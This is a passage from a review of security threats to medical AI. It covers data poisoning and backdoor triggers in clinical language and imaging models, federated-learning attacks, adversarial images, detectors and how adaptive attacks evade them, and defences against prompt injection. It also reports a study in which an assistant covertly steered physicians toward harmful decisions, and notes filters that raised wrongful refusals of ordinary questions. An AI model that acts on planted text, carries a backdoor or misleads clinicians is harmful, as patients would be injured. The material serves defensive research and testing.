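*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* gives the most direct evidence on clinical text. Besides testing the hostile prompts described earlier, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 hospital discharge notes, once with normal answers and once with harmful ones. The table shows how often each model made a recommendation on 200 other notes after clean and after poisoned fine-tuning.

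| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

PMC-Llama had largely ignored the hostile request for the drug combination, but fine-tuning on poisoned data changed it as much as the other models. A model that resists planted instructions may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoning.

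In these results every training answer was harmful. When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers, the attack grew stronger as the share of harmful answers rose. For CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at around 75%, while for vaccines and ultrasound it kept growing. The researchers conclude that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned examples than attacks on general tasks.

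The poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored close to the clean ones on three medical benchmarks, but there were measurable differences. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the model trained to oppose vaccination scored 69.9% and the clean version scored 73.6%, a gap of nearly four standard errors. A hospital that buys a finished model couldn't detect such a gap because it has no clean version for comparison.

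Checking the weights has the same problem. Fine-tuning on harmful answers changed the weights of Llama 3.3 more, but without a reference model nobody can tell what counts as a large change. Rewording the input lowered the attack success rate on the fine-tuned GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on average. When the attacker had used reworded prompts in training, the rate fell by only 10 points, and on Llama 3.3 rewording no longer helped.

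An attacker can also change a model without touching any training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an earlier demonstration in which someone uploaded an edited copy of GPT-J, an open model, to a public download site. Checks on training data would miss both, so a developer also needs to know where downloaded weights came from.

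### Are 100 to 500 samples always enough?

The January 2026 framework paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, says that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems regardless of dataset size. It cites five works for this claim, none of which appears to be a medical experiment.

The claim about dataset size rests mainly on Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 general language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Every poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained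 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether Llama 3.1 8B obeyed harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model react negatively to a chosen phrase across general language tasks. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies like this one did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data, so these studies cannot show that dataset size is irrelevant.

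The framework paper's summary table lists "clinical documentation and diagnosis" as the application of experiments on standard language datasets, which makes the evidence look more medical than it is. That row cites Wan and colleagues, but its model sizes and its 250 to 500 samples match those of Souly and colleagues. Its 60% to 80% success rate doesn't match the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, which measured how garbled the text became.

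| Experiment | Medical? | Trigger? | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly, pretraining | No | Yes | 250 documents at every model size |
| Souly, fine-tuning | No | Yes | A roughly constant number of examples |
| Wan, fine-tuning | No | Yes | As few as 100 examples |
| Alber, pretraining | Yes | No | About 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens |
| Patient notes, fine-tuning | Yes | No | More effect with a larger poisoned share |

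The results are consistent with each other if the effect of clean data depends on whether it contradicts the poison. Almost no clean document contains a rare trigger, so adding clean data does little to weaken the backdoor. Ordinary notes and articles do contradict a false claim about vaccines, so the poisoned share of the training data should matter more for that kind of attack. Alber and colleagues assumed that the share matters when they estimated that poisoning Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles instead of 2,000.

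Testers can therefore reasonably assume that a few hundred poisoned samples are enough to plant a simple trigger in a text model of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one type of pretraining backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Backdoors in medical images

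For imaging, the framework paper reports success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images. It doesn't name the datasets, referring only to "some medical imaging datasets", and it cites a 2019 paper on backdoors in neural networks generally. Its example of a radiology model that misses early lung cancers after an insider adds 250 images is hypothetical. Its estimate that such an attack would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is also hypothetical and comes from expert judgement.

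The method is plausible because a network can learn a mark on an X-ray as easily as a mark on any other picture, but the choice of trigger limits the attacker. If the trigger is an artificial mark, someone must also place it on a patient's film. The framework paper also considers triggers that occur naturally, such as features linked to a patient's age or ethnicity. Nobody has to add these to the film, but they appear in ordinary test data, so breaking down results by patient group can reveal them. Investigators might still mistake the pattern for ordinary bias.

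### Hospitals that train a model together

In *federated learning*, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them and returns the updated model. This protects privacy, but no one outside a hospital can inspect the data behind its changes. A dishonest participant can poison its own records or send false weight changes.

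Suppose four honest hospitals want to raise a weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth sends −10. The average becomes −1.2, so one hospital has reversed the direction of training. A server can resist this by using the median, which is 0.9. But the attacker could send 0.8, the same as an honest hospital, and the median would still be 0.9 instead of 1.0, the median of the four honest values. The shift is small, but an attacker can repeat it for millions of weights over many rounds of training.

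The framework paper cites general security research showing that attackers can get around such robust averaging by keeping their changes within the normal range. Its figure for a medical setting is less well supported. It reports at least 60% success from one malicious participant with 250 samples, but cites Wan and colleagues, who studied data that users submit to a common pool.

### What a blockchain can and cannot prove

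Shinde and colleagues propose protecting medical AI with a *blockchain*, a ledger that many organisations hold in identical copies. Each new block contains a hash of the block before it, so anyone who changes an old entry creates a mismatch with the other copies. In this design, hospitals keep their records but put a hash of each one on the ledger. Before training, software computes the hashes again and rejects any record that has changed. The ledger also stores the weight changes that each hospital sends during federated learning.

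This would catch someone who alters scans or labels after registration, provided the hash covers the label too. It would also show which hospital sent a suspicious change. A signed log kept by one trusted organisation can do both without a blockchain, but a shared ledger may help when the participants don't trust any one of them to keep the log.

A matching hash does not show that a record was true when it entered the ledger. The framework paper describes a hypothetical scheme in which 200 to 500 paid recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which AI scribes then write into the record. The scheme is speculative and has no precedent, but the visits would be real and the hashes would match. A scan that was mislabelled before entry, or a fraudulent paper, would also have a matching hash.

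The ledger also gives little protection when the model is in use. Shinde and colleagues say that hashes make adversarial images easy to detect, but a hash can reveal a change only if someone registered the original image. If a dishonest clinic altered a new photograph before registering it, the ledger would record the altered version as genuine.

The design for text and sound has several computers on the network run the model and combine their answers. If they all run the same model on the same altered note, they will all make the same error. For sound, each computer analyses a different segment, and a combined result that disagrees with the first answer suggests an attack. But a short segment of a normal cough recording might also give a different answer. The design is a conceptual framework, with no experiments to show how often either problem would occur.

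### How to check a training set

A developer can do all of these steps. A hospital that buys a finished model can do the last three and ask the vendor for evidence of the others. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Record where everything came from.** For each record, keep its source, its date, who labelled it and a hash of both the data and the label. Do the same for downloaded datasets and pretrained weights. Note which version of the data trained which version of the model, so that you can remove one contributor's records and retrain.
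2. **Look for outliers before pooling the data.** Suppose one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images, 250 of them poisoned. They are 1.25% of that hospital's images but only 0.025% of the combined million. A random sample of 300 from that hospital has about a 98% chance of including at least one, while 3,000 from the combined set have only about a 53% chance. Have experts relabel the sample without seeing the original labels, and compare label rates between contributors. Look also for repeated marks or phrases that nearly always occur with one label.
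3. **Inspect how the model represents the data.** For each label, compare the network's internal values across the training images. A small group that stands apart from the rest may share a trigger, though it may also be a rare disease or an unusual scanner. Wan and colleagues warn that filtering out suspicious data gave only moderate protection and reduced accuracy, so have someone examine the group before deleting it.
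4. **Search for triggers.** Add suspicious marks or phrases to clean inputs and count how many answers change to the same label. Repeat this with random marks of the same size, and if possible on a model from a different source, because a patch can mislead an ordinary network too. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, triggers that closely resembled the real one usually had no effect, so a near guess would have missed the backdoor.
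5. **Audit the model on independent data.** Use cases that none of the training contributors collected or labelled. Report missed disease by patient group, disease type, scanner and hospital. For a language model, ask open questions on topics where someone could profit from a false answer, such as vaccines and widely sold drugs, and have clinicians grade the replies.
6. **Compare models over time.** Run each new version on the same cases as the last one and investigate any group of patients whose answers change together. The framework paper suggests also comparing models from different suppliers. Nobody has tested its version of this in clinical use, and models that learned from the same poisoned source could agree on the same wrong answer.

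If a check finds poisoned data, the developer should remove it and retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on it, because further training on clean data may leave some of the backdoor in place.

Developers should also test whether their checks work. They can make three copies of the training set, plant a harmless trigger in 100, 250 and 500 records respectively, and train a model on each copy. They then give the data and models to a colleague who doesn't know what the trigger is. This shows how many samples a backdoor needs in that system, which no published medical study has established. If the colleague misses a trigger that works, finding nothing in the real data is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

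## Choosing and checking defences for classifiers

Developers can train a classifier on attacked examples, clean its inputs, screen for attacked inputs, combine dissimilar networks, or prove that small changes to an input can't alter the classifier's answer. Each of these defences reduces accuracy, uses computing time or takes up staff attention. Much of the evidence that they work comes from tests using attacks that were designed without regard to the defence.

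### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the attacked examples keep their correct labels. Dong and colleagues write the method as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

The inner part is the attack. For each training image x, a program uses PGD to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked image. The program repeats both parts for every batch of images, so each attack targets the model's current weights. With ten PGD steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

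The table gives results from Dong and colleagues' benchmark, with ε set to eight grey levels in both training and testing. The retinal task has four labels and the skin task has three. After ordinary training, all six classifiers had at most 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Task and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack, adversarial training |
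|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Wide-ResNet | 63.7% | 57.9% | 41.5% |
| Retina, ResNet-18 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 28.3% |
| Retina, MobileNetV2 | 48.5% | 44.9% | 24.2% |
| Skin, Wide-ResNet | 69.6% | 62.4% | 31.8% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Skin, MobileNetV2 | 57.3% | 50.6% | 23.2% |

These gains are smaller than they look. Under attack, none of the hardened skin classifiers was as accurate as a program that always gives the most common of the three labels, which would still be right at least a third of the time.

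The defence worked better against weaker attackers. With a limit of one grey level, the hardened ResNet-18 skin classifier kept 47.9% accuracy, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary version. When attackers built the images using another network, with a limit of eight levels, the hardened ResNet-18 retinal classifier's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%, while the ordinary version's fell from 50.0% to 18.7%.

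The benchmark is a poor guide to which variant of adversarial training to use. The HAT variant gave the best retinal result under AutoAttack on Wide-ResNet (43.9%) but the worst on ResNet-18 (1.7%). The retinal classifiers were also trained on only 960 images, so a commercial product could behave quite differently.

Recent studies report a similar trade-off. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. It fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on cross-sectional scans of the retina. *SORA* (2026) describes a faster method that uses a single attack step. Its tissue classifier was 84.9% accurate on clean images and 35.5% under AutoAttack at eight grey levels. Adversarial training does not always reduce performance on clean images, however. Dong and colleagues'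 chest X-ray classifier had a clean AUC of 0.71 with and without it.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy because it teaches a model to ignore fragile patterns, some of which do predict disease. *Useful nonrobust features* showed that such patterns are predictive by altering each training image so that a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then training a new network on the altered images with those labels. The labels would look wrong to a specialist, but the new network still classified 59% of genuine tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

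Ignoring them can also help when there is no attacker. On blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded tissue images, the hardened model scored 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. However, the ordinary model had not been trained on degraded images, and training it on them might close the gap with less effort.

### What lost accuracy means for missed disease

A fall in clean accuracy affects patients even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a screening service reads 10,000 images a year, 500 of which show disease. If adversarial training lowers the share of these 500 that the program detects from 90% to 80%, the program misses 100 patients instead of 50.

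Overall accuracy can hide this, so developers should set the ordinary and hardened versions to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many cases each misses.

Raff and colleagues proposed a risk calculation for deciding when hardening a classifier is worth the lost accuracy. The tissue classifier above lost 12.5 percentage points. Suppose that, under attack, the hardened version is 57% to 74% accurate, the range across the study's five datasets, and the ordinary version is always wrong. The hardened version then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 14% to 18% of inputs are attacks. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%. Few hospitals would expect even 2% of inputs to be attacks, but an insurer that pays claims automatically based on a classifier's answer might.

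### Input cleaning and compression

Cleaning removes fine detail from an image before it reaches the classifier, and may remove the perturbation too. JPEG compression discards faint, rapidly varying patterns, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A learned denoiser is a network trained to restore the clean image. Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, which makes many noisy copies of an image, denoises them and takes a majority vote. The diagnostic model itself stays the same, which is convenient for a product already in service.

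Cleaning a medical image could also remove signs of disease. Dong and colleagues warn that these often occupy only a few pixels. A filter strong enough to erase an attack might also erase the calcium specks that can indicate breast cancer.

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training alone reduced attack success on skin images by 58%. Adding JPEG compression, median filtering and denoising blocked 72% of attacked inputs. This evidence is weak because the paper gives the combined defence's accuracy on clean images both as 89% of the original and as a 3% drop, describes a poisoning tool in its methods although the defence results concern evasion attacks, and reports no adaptive attack. Cleaning inputs is easy enough to try, but the blurring filter in pathology failed against a recomputed pattern, which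 is a reason not to rely on cleaning.

### Detectors of attacked inputs

A detector flags suspicious inputs for a person to check. The best one that Ma and colleagues tested, kernel density, compares the values the classifier computes internally for an image with those for training images with the same label. Attacked images have almost no close neighbours among the training images, while clean ones have many. Kernel density had an AUC above 0.99 for all four attacks on retinal, chest and skin images. Another detector, trained only on images attacked with FGSM, also perfectly separated clean images from those attacked by the other three methods.

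*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) explains why these attacks stand out from normal inputs. In a network with two labels, the last layer gives each internal value one weight for each label. The attack raises the wrong label's score and lowers the correct one's, so each step pushes a given value in the same direction. After many steps, the values lie far outside the normal range. Yao and colleagues also found that attacks can shift internal values further for medical images than for everyday photographs.

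Even a detector with a high AUC can raise far more false alarms than there are attacks. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, staff will check about 100 clean images for every attack. A detector also does nothing about the attacks it misses, as *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out.

### Ensembles of dissimilar networks

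An *ensemble* combines the answers of several networks. Networks trained the same way tend to share weaknesses, so one attack can fool them all. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to prevent this by making three networks dissimilar.

*Decorrelation* adds a penalty to the training loss when a linear formula can predict one network's internal values from another's. *Fourier partitioning* filters the signal so that the networks work from different frequencies. The ensemble averages its three networks' answers and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

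The table shows results on single-channel ECGs with four labels. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the ensemble flagged as uncertain under the stronger attack, averaged over all possible thresholds.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 10 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 50 | Wrong answers flagged, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
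| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 22.8% |

Dissimilar networks were almost always wrong under the stronger attack, but they usually disagreed with each other, which would let the system refer the recording to a clinician. Adversarial training gave far more correct answers but flagged fewer of its mistakes. On a harder dataset with 12 channels and nine labels, adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%, while the dissimilar networks stayed at 80.3%.

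Decorrelation adds only about ten minutes to the roughly six hours of training per network. The hospital must then run three networks and have clinicians read the recordings with uncertain results.

The attacks in this study tried only to change the diagnosis. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty score could also penalise disagreement between the networks, to find a change that makes all three confidently wrong in the same way. The attacks also ran for only 20 steps. The paper is inconsistent about whether they targeted one network or all three, but if they alternated, each network received only about seven steps. The 68.3% figure therefore probably overstates how well the defence would work against an informed attacker.

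### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. *Randomised smoothing* is the best-known kind that works with large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large a change its guarantee covers.

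The software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each. It classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, the result can't change as long as the size of the perturbation is below:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R is about 0.58.

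The guarantee is proved for the worst possible network, so it doesn't depend on the network's design. An attack that changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the boundary between two labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. The share of copies that keep the original label then falls from 99% to 91% for an attack of size 0.25, to 63% for size 0.5, and to 50% for size 0.58, when the vote could change.

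The guarantee holds, but only for small changes. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over them, a change of size 0.58 alters each value by 0.0015 (0.58 divided by the square root of 150,528), or about 0.4 of a grey level. Image files store only whole levels, so in practice the guarantee covers a shift of one level in about 22,000 of the values. An attack that moves every value by four levels has a size of about 6.1, about ten times the limit. Covering it at p = 0.99 would take noise with σ = 2.6, which would obscure the image.

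Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier for a radius of 0.5 was 67% accurate on clean images, and 49% of its answers were both correct and guaranteed to that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Adding adversarial training raised the share of correct and guaranteed answers at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%, according to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

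The method is also slow, because the software has to estimate p by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. Even if the network gives the same answer for every copy, 100 copies support a radius of only 0.37 at σ = 0.25 with 99.9% confidence, while 1,000 support 0.62 and 100,000 support 0.95. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough, with minimal loss. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of runs with one run of a second network that estimates the result.

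Medical work on certification is at an early stage. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out that smoothing protects the label but not the confidence score, which may determine whether a doctor looks again. They tried to set limits on how far an attack of size 0.1 can distort confidence in 11 medical image tasks. Their limits held for 90% to 99% of confidence ranges with vision transformers on data like the training data, and less often on different data. The limits are not strict proofs, which would hold every time, because they rely on an approximate slope.

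A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate covers only changes to the image the software received, and that an attacker may already have altered that image. If a dishonest clinic submits a manipulated photograph, the software can certify the wrong answer. A program that gives every image the same label would earn a perfect certificate. The usual guarantees also don't cover rotated images or backdoors.

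### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many published defences fail because their designers tested them with attacks made for undefended models. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many of them. Some defences only hide the gradient. If a cleaning step rounds pixel values, a tiny change to the image leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them another way. Adversarial training can fail for a different reason. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model may learn to resist only the type of attack it trained on.

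An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. A fair adaptive test should do the following:

1. **Reveal the defence.** Give the tester the weights, the cleaning steps, the detector and its threshold. Keep back only secrets that a real attacker could not learn, such as the random noise drawn for each image.
2. **Attack everything together.** If the product has a detector, search for a change that lowers loss(wrong label) + λ × detector score, and try several values of the weight λ. For an ensemble, replace the detector score with the disagreement between networks.
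3. **Get around hidden gradients.** Use a smooth approximation of any step that rounds or compresses values. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws.
4. **Try attacks that need no gradient.** Include transferred images and a query attack. If either beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack is faulty.
5. **Change the kind of attack.** Test a model that trained on small pixel changes against patches, rotations and larger values of ε.
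6. **Count complete successes.** An attack succeeds if the answer is wrong and nothing flags it. Report clean accuracy and false alarms from the same version with the same threshold.

Someone other than the designer should run the test, with enough time to try new ideas after the first ones fail. AutoAttack is a useful minimum, but it isn't adaptive, because it runs the same four attacks on every model and isn't designed to evade a separate detector.

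Detectors that catch ordinary attacks on medical images can miss attacks designed to avoid them, so the claim that such attacks are easy to detect holds only for the ordinary kind. Yao and colleagues designed an attack to avoid detection. They modelled the normal range of a classifier's internal values at each layer, then added a term to the attack that pulls the altered image's values towards the part of that range where normal values are most concentrated. The sensitivity that makes ordinary attacks on medical images stand out also made this easier to do. On three medical datasets, including one of 3D scans, the attack evaded a range of leading detectors with only small pixel changes.

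*Medical Aegis* (2021) likewise reports that this method can completely bypass existing detectors. Its own detector had an AUC above 0.90 against most attacks built with knowledge of its design, but that figure comes from the detector's designers and needs an independent test. The claim therefore holds only when the attacker runs standard attack software and doesn't know that a detector is there. A buyer whose vendor promises 99% detection should ask for the detection rate against attacks also designed to lower the detector's score.

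### Matching the defence to the threat

The table applies this evidence to the systems and attackers described earlier.

| System and threat | Defence to consider | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier: outsider with noise built on another model | Adversarial training at a small ε | Good in a benchmark, untested in commercial products | Often 2 to 12 points of clean accuracy, and longer training |
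| Image classifier: attacker with the weights | Restrict access to the weights, then adversarial training | Partial: still often wrong at eight grey levels | As above |
| Image classifier: attacker using standard software | Detector, with a person checking alerts | Strong against ordinary attacks, poor against informed ones | Staff time for false alarms |
| Image classifier already in service: faint noise | Compression or filtering | Weak: recomputed attacks can get through | Possible loss of small lesions |
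| Image archive: intruder alters stored scans | Digital signature from the scanner | Strong for changes made after signing | Compatible scanners and software |
| Skin or retinal tool: clinic controls the camera | Independent repeat photograph or examination before payment | No defence in this section reliably covers staged or rotated images | Staff time and delay |
| ECG classifier: altered signal | Dissimilar networks that refer uncertain cases | One study, with no attack on the uncertainty score | Three networks to run, plus referrals |
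| Any image classifier: a proof is essential | Randomised smoothing | Proven, but only for about 0.4 of a grey level per value | Lower accuracy and up to thousands of runs per image |
| Text classifier: reworded notes | Adversarial training on replacements that clinicians have checked | Moderate, mostly from older models | Clinicians' time |
| Voice classifier: faint added sound | Adversarial training, with a clinician confirming the result | Poor for Parkinson's speech | Lower clean accuracy and clinicians' time |

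## Limiting harm from language models, and what clinicians can catch

No known method reliably stops a language model from following hostile text, so developers add other protections. These range from a reminder in the prompt to a clinician who reads the answer before acting on it.

### Cautionary prompts

The easiest protection to add is a short reminder in the prompt to verify a doubtful request or refer it to a person. A team led by Mount Sinai published a test of such reminders in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how the researchers gave 20 open models 601 cases containing clinical instructions, some of them unsafe. They made 501 cases from 50 invented templates and took the other 100 from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. For each case, the models chose between safe and potentially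 harmful actions. The researchers varied the wording and the reminders and repeated the runs, which produced more than 10 million answers.

The models made harmful choices 16.6% of the time without a reminder and 10.1% with one. The reminders therefore prevented about four in ten harmful choices, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

Social pressure in the prompt seems to have caused many of the harmful choices. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites what looks like an earlier version of the same study, in which such pressure raised the rate of harmful choices from 9.6% to 16%. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the reminders roughly cancelled the effect of the pressure but did not prevent the errors that the models made without it.

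The models also gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of cases. Some of the other sets of ten included both safe and harmful choices, so one safe answer is weak evidence that a model will answer the same prompt safely again. The cases were multiple-choice, and the study does not estimate how often deployed products cause harm.

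A reminder is only more text in the model's input, and an attacker can add text to counter it. When Clusmann and colleagues tested a reminder as a defense against instructions hidden in cancer images, only one of four models improved significantly.

### Filters before and after the model

An input filter removes hostile text before the main model receives it. Lee and colleagues tested two filters, both using a small language model, on MPIB, their benchmark of planted medical text. One rewrites the user's message to keep the medical question but remove suspicious commands, and the other removes commands from retrieved documents. The researchers also tried a system prompt that gives the developer's instructions priority over retrieved text.

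The table averages their results over 13 models. Serious harm means an answer that the judge graded 3 or 4 out of 4.

| Defence | Serious harm, attack in the question | Serious harm, attack in a document | Ordinary questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 28.0% | 9.6% |
| Priority for the developer's instructions | 80.0% | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| Message filter | 69.3% | 26.2% | 9.8% |
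| Document filter | 79.9% | 25.2% | 9.6% |
| Message and document filters combined | 73.5% | 24.3% | 11.6% |

The message filter helped most against attacks in the question, but even the best pairing of model and defence gave seriously harmful answers to 50.7% of them. The combined filters did worse against these attacks than the message filter alone, so developers can't assume that adding another defence makes a product safer. Combining the filters also raised one medical model's wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 33.6%.

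The benchmark's unreadable verdicts probably inflate the absolute rates. Lee and colleagues describe the filters as diagnostic tools rather than finished products, so a commercial filter might do better.

An output filter checks a language model's answer. Wu and colleagues built one from five sets of fixed rules. The rules check the answer's format, its completeness, whether it stays within what the software is authorized to do, whether the model used its tools correctly, and whether its answers are consistent. If an answer breaks a rule, the software prompts the model to repair it. If the repair fails, the software can withhold the answer and refer the case to a clinician.

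With referral switched on, no more than 6% of what users received from any of the five models tested broke a rule. Without it, the figure ranged from 0% to 50% across models. The workload for clinicians also varied. More than 99% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers went straight to the user, compared with fewer than half of a small Qwen model's.

A larger test used 2,935 scenarios based on patient records from three hospital sites. Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of them without the filter, but none of the answers delivered with the filter and referral in place broke a rule.

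An answer can follow every rule and still be dangerous. An emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from the larger test without knowing the filter's verdicts. Of the 30 that the filter had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them as potentially catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. With only one reviewer and 30 passed answers, the true rate of potentially harmful answers among them could be between about 7% and 34%.

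Those were ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who wants the model to recommend the wrong drug needs the filter to miss the same kind of error. The evidence check for AI scribes has a similar gap, because it accepts a false statement if someone said it aloud.

### Keeping instructions apart from documents

The table shows that telling models to give priority to the developer's instructions barely changed the average harm, and the effect was inconsistent across models. For Qwen 2.5 72B, serious harm from planted documents fell from five of 64 answers (7.8%) to one (1.6%). For a medical version of Llama, it rose from 64.1% to 71.9%.

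A stronger design keeps free text away from the model that makes the decision. For example, one model could read a referral letter and fill in only the drug, the dose and the date. Ordinary software would then check that each entry had the right form before passing it to a second model, which would make the decision. A hidden command to promote a product would fail this check because it is not a drug, a dose or a date.

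A false dose would still get through because it has the right form. The software should therefore record the source of each value, so that a clinician can see whether a dose came from an outside letter or the hospital pharmacy.

### Limits on what the software may do

Permissions are more dependable than prompts because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model reads. If an agent's account can't sign orders, a planted sentence can't make the agent sign one.

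Bettelheim reports that experts worry an agent with broad access could change doctors' orders, or that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over a doctor's agent and search for sensitive information. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at the security company Imprivata, suggests giving an agent credentials that let it do a task only for a set time. A hospital could also limit an agent to the current patient's record, let it draft orders but not sign them, and block messages to outside addresses.

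Simple checks should not depend on the model either. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Klang and colleagues in which six language models made 1.2 million requests to health-record tools and often failed to detect mismatched patient identities. An ordinary program can compare two patient numbers and stop the request if they differ.

Wu and colleagues tested their filter, which includes rules for tool use, on 300 tasks for medical agents. Rule violations stayed at or near zero, even after further training had made the model worse at following the rules. The test did not measure harm to patients.

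Permissions do not stop an agent from misusing the access it has. An agent allowed to draft orders can draft a harmful one, and a doctor with dozens of drafts to approve might sign it.

### Will a clinician catch the error?

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, the October 2026 experiment with 225 physicians, is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to review the output, a common answer to these gaps. The physicians came from 42 countries and eight disciplines, and all worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve conditions. They made several diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI assistant.

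Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions that the physician did not know about. In the aligned condition, the model steered the physician towards correct options, and in the adversarial condition towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed on both sets of options beforehand. The table covers 2,485 decision points.

| Result | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
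| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic manipulation.

The 49% figure is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary practice. The physicians worked on prepared cases from a single specialty, whereas on a real ward they could examine the patient again, and a nurse or pharmacist might question the order. The assistant also had instructions to mislead throughout, which is closer to an attack by someone who controls the system prompt than to a single false sentence in a referral letter.

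The comparison also does not show how the physicians would have done alone. The aligned assistant steered them towards the right answer, so part of the fall from 83% to 25% may reflect the loss of good advice.

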